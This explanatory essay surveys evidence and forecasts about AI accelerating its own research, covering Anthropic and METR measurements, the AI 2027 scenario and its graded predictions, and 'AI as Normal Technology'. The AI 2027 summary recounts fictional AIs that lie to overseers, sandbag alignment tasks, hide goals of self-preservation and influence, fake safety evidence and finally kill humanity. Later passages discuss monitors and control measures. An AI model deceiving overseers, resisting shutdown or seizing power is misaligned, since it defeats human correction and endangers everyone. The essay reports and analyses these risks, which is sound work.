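Anthropic also gives each new model the same programming test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, misread this as Claude running its own code 52 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that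 nobody should expect the same gain in real training. The comparison between models is more informative than the number 52, because it shows that AI has become much better at improving training code when the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result. This helps in judging how much AI could add in each round of building better AI, but the test does not measure how much faster the code that trains the largest models could be made.

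### Whether AI can choose good experiments

Research requires deciding what to try next as well as programming. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The step proposed by Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time.

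Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In another 127 moments, when the human's step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, since every model faced the same decisions. People also still choose most of the problems, as they did in April for an alignment project in which Claude agents designed all the experiments.

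Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compare AI with people more fairly in *TasteVal*. They built eight research tasks, such as choosing the best training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The person or model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use one high-end AI chip for 40 hours. If a model needed 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, it counted as twice as efficient.

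Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models are quickly getting better at reaching a given result with fewer experiments. Their efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

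The tests therefore mainly provide evidence about C, computing power. Halving the computing a researcher needs for a result helps as much as doubling the computing time, so better judgement about experiments could partly make up for a shortage of chips. TasteVal provides less evidence about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not reward new ideas. If AI research eventually depends on such ideas, the three-month trend could slow.

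The tasks were also unusually tidy. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out their own measure of success, as researchers often do. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be chance. The baseline experts could see their scores, so they might also have done worse without them. In another comparison, the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored smaller improvements, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this.

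Jaffe and Sherburn then ask whether such progress could sustain itself. In an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, it does so only if research effort rises by more than 0.154 for each point on an index of general AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual rise at about 0.09, which is too low, but they did not count improvements in AI's choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn add these, progress becomes self-sustaining for most of the plausible range, provided AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, but it shows how much could depend on automating the last part of the work.

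### Longer tasks and faster progress

The length of tasks that AI can complete also keeps growing. In January, METR (2026) calculated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In June, Anthropic put the recent doubling time at four months, and METR's figure in November was 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including attempts in which they failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short.

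Task length measures A only for certain kinds of work, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that the human times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that AI could do such tasks with perfect reliability. It might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

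The most direct evidence about the speed of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of a general capability index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was only 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than the index showed, or its newer models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

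Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still report the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

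The assessment measures dA/dt, the speed of progress, but r cannot be inferred from that alone. A doubling of speed could be a one-off gain, such as from better tools, which would raise k and leave the shape of the curve unchanged, or it could be the start of an acceleration in which each improvement speeds up the next. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot distinguish the two, because what happens later depends on how the relationship changes at higher levels of ability. Even if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, the curve might never reach infinity. Ord suggests that companies should report their generation times, which none of the measurements above include.

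### Whether computing power will hold it back

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Some progress comes from using more computing power, which has not accelerated, so algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

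Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments are equally important, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, which has the same effect as setting λ to 0.5. Speeding up discovery two to three times would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required increase in labour is now around tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate a factor of about twelve. These figures are fairly close, but Cotra's depends on assumptions about research that nobody has tested at this scale, and the staff's estimate has the usual weaknesses of informal surveys.

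Davidson, who has also modelled intelligence explosions, is more cautious. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link but weaker evidence for the second, which a shortage of computing power would limit. He argues that progress has roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, and that this refutes some economists' claim that extra labour would achieve very little without such growth. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also be impossible to discover without training larger models.

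The newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That observation covers only the speeds Anthropic has reached so far. Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

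### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways this could continue. In the slowest, progress stalls. This could happen because the exponential trends turn out to be S-curves, because more computing power and data don't produce good research judgement, or because energy and chips run short. Today's AI would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure is still improving.

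In the scenario it describes as most likely, AI automates much of its own development while people continue to set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The work that still needs people would limit the pace, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For example, if AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. Anthropic already faces this limit because its engineers have trouble reviewing code as quickly as Claude writes it.

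In the fastest scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors. Computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods would determine how fast AI improved, and people would mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic is especially unsure what would happen to alignment. The systems might solve alignment problems that people have not, or today's rare failures might grow more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. The rest of society would still change more slowly than AI, because even a more intelligent system cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades.

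The two faster futures differ mainly in whether people remain one of the slow steps in each round. While they do, the generation time cannot fall much below the time they need to understand a result and decide what to do next. This slows progress but gives them regular chances to notice a problem.

### What the sceptics argued and how it has held up

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). It requires growth that accelerates and continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders, including Chalmers, have not provided strong enough evidence for it. He expects ideas to become harder to find, slow steps in the process to hold up the rest, and physics to limit the hardware. He also points out that exponential growth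 in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance at chess.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithmic. A program whose rating rises steadily is exponentially improving its odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad's main point still holds, since the evidence of unusually fast progress at Anthropic covers about a year, and a few rapid rounds of improvement do not guarantee many more. But the case for caution does not depend on the extreme growth he doubts, because even a limited explosion could be too fast for people to correct their mistakes.

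Other critics doubt Anthropic's evidence or its motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company published its essay only days after filing confidentially to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that AI writing more code showed it was helpful but was not a great leap. He was right that code alone proves little. METR's later estimate is harder to dismiss as marketing, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and measured how fast the models were improving. But Anthropic had control over what METR could publish, and sceptics can still reasonably object to that.

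Later data have made some confident claims from 2025 out of date. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that AI was progressing smoothly, with no inflection that would suggest self-improvement. But he calculated his chart's curve from the growth in computing power, using a formula that relates computing power to a model's errors, so it could not have shown any extra progress from AI-designed algorithms. Within weeks, the efficiency that TasteVal measures began to double much faster, and METR's index shows a similar acceleration.

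El Louadi also argued that returns were diminishing because yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Progress has sped up on measures without such a low ceiling, such as task length. His point that AI was becoming more expensive to develop is still fair, and nobody has shown that AI could keep improving if spending stopped growing.

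Two of his other claims have held up better. No AI system is known to have kept improving itself without people, and he wrote that people had devised every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. TasteVal found no component that a model had invented, which is consistent with the claim about architectures, though its tasks gave models little reason to invent one. Anthropic replies that such breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up research before it has a major new idea of its own.

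## A transition within a few years: the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story that starts in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. It covers what companies and governments would do as AI improves, which growth equations leave out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

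### From coding agents to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its AI agents are unreliable at errands such as ordering food but useful for programming. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because automating its research would let it outpace everyone else. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI.

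China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so in mid-2026 its government begins merging the country's AI projects around another fictional company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. From then on, American officials see any delay as a chance for China to catch up.

In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help make two breakthroughs. The first lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. These lists can carry over a thousand times more information from one step to the next than words can, but people cannot read them. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain gets better answers from a model by letting it think for longer or running many copies, trains a new model to produce such answers directly, and repeats the process. The result is Agent-3, which programs better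 than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed.

People now struggle to check Agent-3's work, because it does in a day what takes them several days to verify. Training also rewards it for results that look good. It is caught lying less often as training goes on, but the safety team can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-3 supervises Agent-4 but cannot follow its reasoning.

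AI 2027 guesses that by this point training would have produced goals nobody intended, such as continuing to do research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. Agent-4 hides these goals and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. Researchers find two signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that measure its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but these tools are prone to false alarms.

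In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company, and its members must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. The story splits here, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue in one version and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

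### The two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives the committee convincing but false evidence that it is safe, and by 2028 it advises most of the government and helps run the military. China's AI is misaligned too. In 2029 the two systems arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces both and secretly serves their goals. For a while people live in comfort, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

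In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them contradicting each other, and discover that Agent-4 has been hiding what it has learned about how AI systems work internally. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. By comparing its reasoning with what they wanted, they find a training method that works and use it to train Safer-2, which is aligned. Each later model helps to check the next, up to a superintelligence called Safer-4.

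The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. It makes a difference because OpenBrain accepts a less capable model so that it can read the model's reasoning. The company can do this because the US government gives it most of its American rivals' computing power, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Even so, the alignment team cannot be sure that Safer-4 is aligned, and if they have made a mistake, they will find out too late to correct it.

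In both endings, humans are no longer needed and lose much of their central place. In the race ending they are obsolete by late 2029, months before the catastrophe, and most of them seem content. In the slowdown ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI and might return power to elected institutions or keep it permanently. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, recommends neither ending and thinks the slowdown depends on optimistic technical assumptions. It has since described the course it would prefer in *AI 2040*.

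### How the authors reached their dates

AI 2027 gives dates for four milestones. In the scenario, a *superhuman coder* arrives in March 2027 that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. In August, a *superhuman AI researcher* can do the same for all the intellectual work of AI research. In November, a third system is vastly better at that work than the best human researcher. Superintelligence follows in December, defined as being much better than the best human at every cognitive task. This definition sets a lower bar than Google DeepMind's.

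For the first milestone, AI 2027 extrapolates METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. The forecast then allows extra time because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

AI 2027 estimates each later gap between milestones in two steps. It first estimates how long the gap would last if only humans worked on the software, then shortens that time according to how much AI would speed up the research. A speed-up multiplier of 4 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in four months without AI. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. In 2027 it rises from 3 in January to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

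OpenBrain goes from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher in five months. If the multiplier stays at 4 from March to May, OpenBrain makes 12 months of ordinary progress in those three months. If the multiplier is 10 in June and July, OpenBrain makes another 20 months of progress in those two. It would then have done 32 months of human research in five months. If both multipliers were half as large, the same research would take ten months.

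The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. Computing power accounts for about half of AI progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast. In AI 2027, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people but speed up research only 50-fold, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. A high multiplier also cannot last indefinitely, because AI would soon reach the limits of a method. With a multiplier of 100, it would take 18 to 37 days to reach limits that people would have reached in five to ten years.

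AI 2027 says its forecasts are much less certain after 2026. The changes it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Its authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, though their median forecasts were later.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The scenario contains enough numbers to check. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its first year with what happened, and in August they did the same for part of 2026 with their colleague Brendan Halstead. These are some of the results:

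| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| AI agents for everyday errands appear in 2025, but few people use them | Correct |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
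| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The gap was two months at most |
| AI takes over much of the coding at AI companies in early 2026 | Largely correct |
| China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | They were about seven months behind |
| By mid-2026 the leading company is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff | Probably wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic were not secure even against AI agents |

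AI 2027 was most accurate on commercial growth and the spread of coding agents, and least accurate on politics. It also predicted that the public would pay much more attention to AI, but the survey chosen to measure this showed no increase.

AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. It was published before METR released a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project later concluded that AI was speeding up research in late 2025 by about as much as the group had thought it was at the start of that year.

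A February 2026 grading of the scenario's predictions put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. By August their estimate was 70–90%. These percentages depend on how the results are combined. In the February grading, the average was about 58–66% if each category of prediction counted equally, but 75% if each prediction did. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule.

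In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that progress was only about a month behind schedule, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's missed SWE-bench prediction. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, faster than before but without the very large jump he had thought possible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey in which other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. They predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%.

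The accuracy of AI 2027's forecast for the length of tasks AI can complete depends on which version is used. AI was improving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained a mistake. The typical run has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. AI will probably miss this, because the best models in METR's November update managed only about one week, even at 50% reliability.

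### How the forecast dates moved

The forecasts behind AI 2027 shifted to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. Since December 2025 they have relied on a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder.

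| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for a superhuman coder, but the model's median is December 2028 and Lifland's own median is 2030 |
| July 2025 | Changes to the model move its median 1.5 years later |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation is 2029, and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
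| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development |

The April 2026 dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows are not strictly comparable, because they concern different milestones and because only some of the forecasters allowed for government intervention in their earlier forecasts. Since August, they have all forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible.

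The AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI researchers would bring AI to that level. At first it set the requirement using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. But nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programming team, or whether any finite length would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

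A simple version of their preferred method uses three estimates from Kokotajlo: AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

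Small changes to these numbers change the predicted date substantially. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the automated coder would arrive in late 2027. If programmers were only 1.04 times as fast in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would not arrive until 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that supported their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Halstead also thought the model's forecast was overconfident, and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

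The November revision followed METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

METR's estimate is uncertain enough that AI could be well behind the scenario. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.24 times. That is about its effect in the scenario in early 2026, when it makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast and leaves computing power unchanged. The estimate also covers only one company.

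The direction of the change still matters for safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If he and the November forecast are both right, AI would take over AI research before anyone knew how to make the results safe.

### Can such a detailed story be right?

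A story with many steps is less likely to come true than any one of its steps. If ten steps each had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance of all ten would be about 11%. Each added detail makes the story less likely but easier to imagine, so a reader can easily become more convinced than the evidence justifies.

The AI Futures Project accepts that *AI 2027* depicts only one of many possible futures, and compares forecasting AI to predicting the course of a third world war. Its members argue that vague forecasts are worse because nobody can check them, and that writing out the whole sequence made them face questions they would otherwise have missed. They also invited others to write competing scenarios and offered prizes for the best. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, explores a future in which two rivals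 are only a month behind OpenBrain, which is closer to how the industry looks now.

This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it does not make this one probable. Many details, such as the theft of Agent-2 or the exact vote, could change without affecting the outcome. But the race ending depends on three conditions: AI automates its own research quickly, training produces dangerous goals, and people fail to detect those goals or respond in time. The authors concede that the third may not hold. They say their story would be considerably more optimistic if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned in readable English, because people would find misalignment much easier to notice.

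Critics also object that the dates depend heavily on judgement. Sarma and colleagues find that in earlier models of this kind, uncertain assumptions about how much research AI can automate largely determine the result, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested those models. The people behind *AI 2027* also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who, when asked what was holding coding agents back, answered, "Actually making it work." On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributes part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to different intuitions about where progress in coding agents is heading.

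The authors respond by publishing their assumptions, letting readers change the numbers in an online version of the model, and revising their dates both earlier and later. Lifland's caution about the first model also looks justified. He set his own median more than a year later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and in August he thought the later date looked more accurate. Publishing the assumptions makes errors easier to find, but the forecasts still depend on judgement.

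Another worry is that a widely read story about an unstoppable race could encourage one. The AI Futures Project denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hopes its story does not come true. The scenario could also lead officials who read it to avoid the race.

A single scenario can show that a disaster could happen without any absurd step, and which decisions the outcome would depend on, but not how likely the disaster is. AI 2027's successful predictions so far are mostly about coding, revenue and the general speed of progress, which it extrapolated from existing trends. They provide little evidence about what goals a superhuman AI would have, or whether a committee would ignore a warning. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating such forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

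The scenario also requires the physical economy to change very quickly after 2027. In the race ending, AI directs the construction of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 points out that countries converted their factories to make weapons in the Second World War, and that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory relies on thousands of suppliers, and a robot economy would also have to expand its supply of materials and energy. Sarma and colleagues describe sceptics who accept that AI may soon become very capable but expect regulation, manufacturing and slow change inside organisations to delay its economic effects by decades.

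## A transition over decades: AI as normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay with a very different forecast. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

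In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to affect society gradually even if it keeps improving rapidly. Their forecast does not depend on AI reaching a limit, unlike the slowest of the three futures Anthropic describes, in which progress stalls. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view.

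### From a new method to changed institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four steps, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate the steps with an example from software:

| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent a method | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
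| Companies turn it into products | A code editor with AI built in | Making AI reliable, and learning what organisations know but never wrote down |
| People start using the products | Individuals create simple apps | Learning new habits and what can go wrong |
| Organisations and laws adapt | Software tailored to each user | Many people and institutions have to change together |

They expect the later steps to set the pace, as happened with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

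Organisations have good reasons to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

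Even a product that works in principle can take a long time to become reliable. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because each round of driving could not safely be much larger than the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which selected such a model automatically, and use of these models rose dramatically. This supports the claim that products matter as much as capabilities, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption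 very quickly.

### Why faster thinking may save little time

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for some experiments, such as drug trials, to finish. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that societies should not let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people.

Suppose a project needs 10 months of thinking and 10 months of testing. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the thinking takes three days, but the project still takes 10.1 months, about half the original 20. Even instant thought would save only three more days.

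A more intelligent AI can also save testing time by choosing better tests. If half the tests were dead ends and the AI skipped them all, the project would take 5.1 months. If nine tenths were dead ends, it would take 1.1 months, about 18 times as fast as before. But the AI would still have to wait for the remaining tests.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes them just as long. In an easy search, a superintelligent agent needed 12 steps and an ordinary one a little over 20, making the superintelligent agent 1.8 times as fast. When three quarters of the hypotheses were dead ends, it was 7.5 times as fast because the ordinary agent slowed to almost 100 steps, while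 the superintelligent agent needed 13.

Luuk concludes that people who expect a sudden takeoff face a dilemma. Intelligence brings a large advantage only in a search full of dead ends, but in the physical world such a search also requires slow tests. Luuk fixed the length of the tests in advance, so the simulation cannot show how slow they have to be. Better instruments could shorten them, and many laboratories could run tests in parallel if the tests don't depend on each other's results.

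Luuk makes an exception for digital work, where tests can be quick. If testing in the example also became 100 times as fast, the whole project would take six days. The exception matters because AI research is largely digital. Its experiments can still be slow and expensive, but they don't require waiting for a patient to recover or a crop to grow.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than those people. They accept that chess is an exception, because a player working with a chess program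 can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends, but they think few real tasks are like chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared AI takeover into two steps: more capable AI gains more power, and more powerful AI escapes human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to align the AI to make its power harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that power. They would give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and have simpler, more reliable AI monitor it. Automatic cut-offs would stop it when something went wrong. They would not have people approve every action, since people would soon start approving everything without looking. Luuk's simulations offer some support for requiring approval at a few critical points. In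 the simulations, these approvals slow a superintelligent agent proportionally more than a random one, because the superintelligent agent wastes so little time otherwise.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. The AI Futures Project reports that by August, OpenAI and Anthropic were not secure even against AI agents, although both had strong reasons to be.

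Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness. Waymo has been cautious and leads the self-driving car industry, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But car crashes are easy to see and to trace to the manufacturer. As they acknowledge, the harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and companies there have had less reason to be careful. A misaligned system that behaved well until it had enough power would cause no visible accidents to learn from.

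### Five scenarios from a plateau to an explosion

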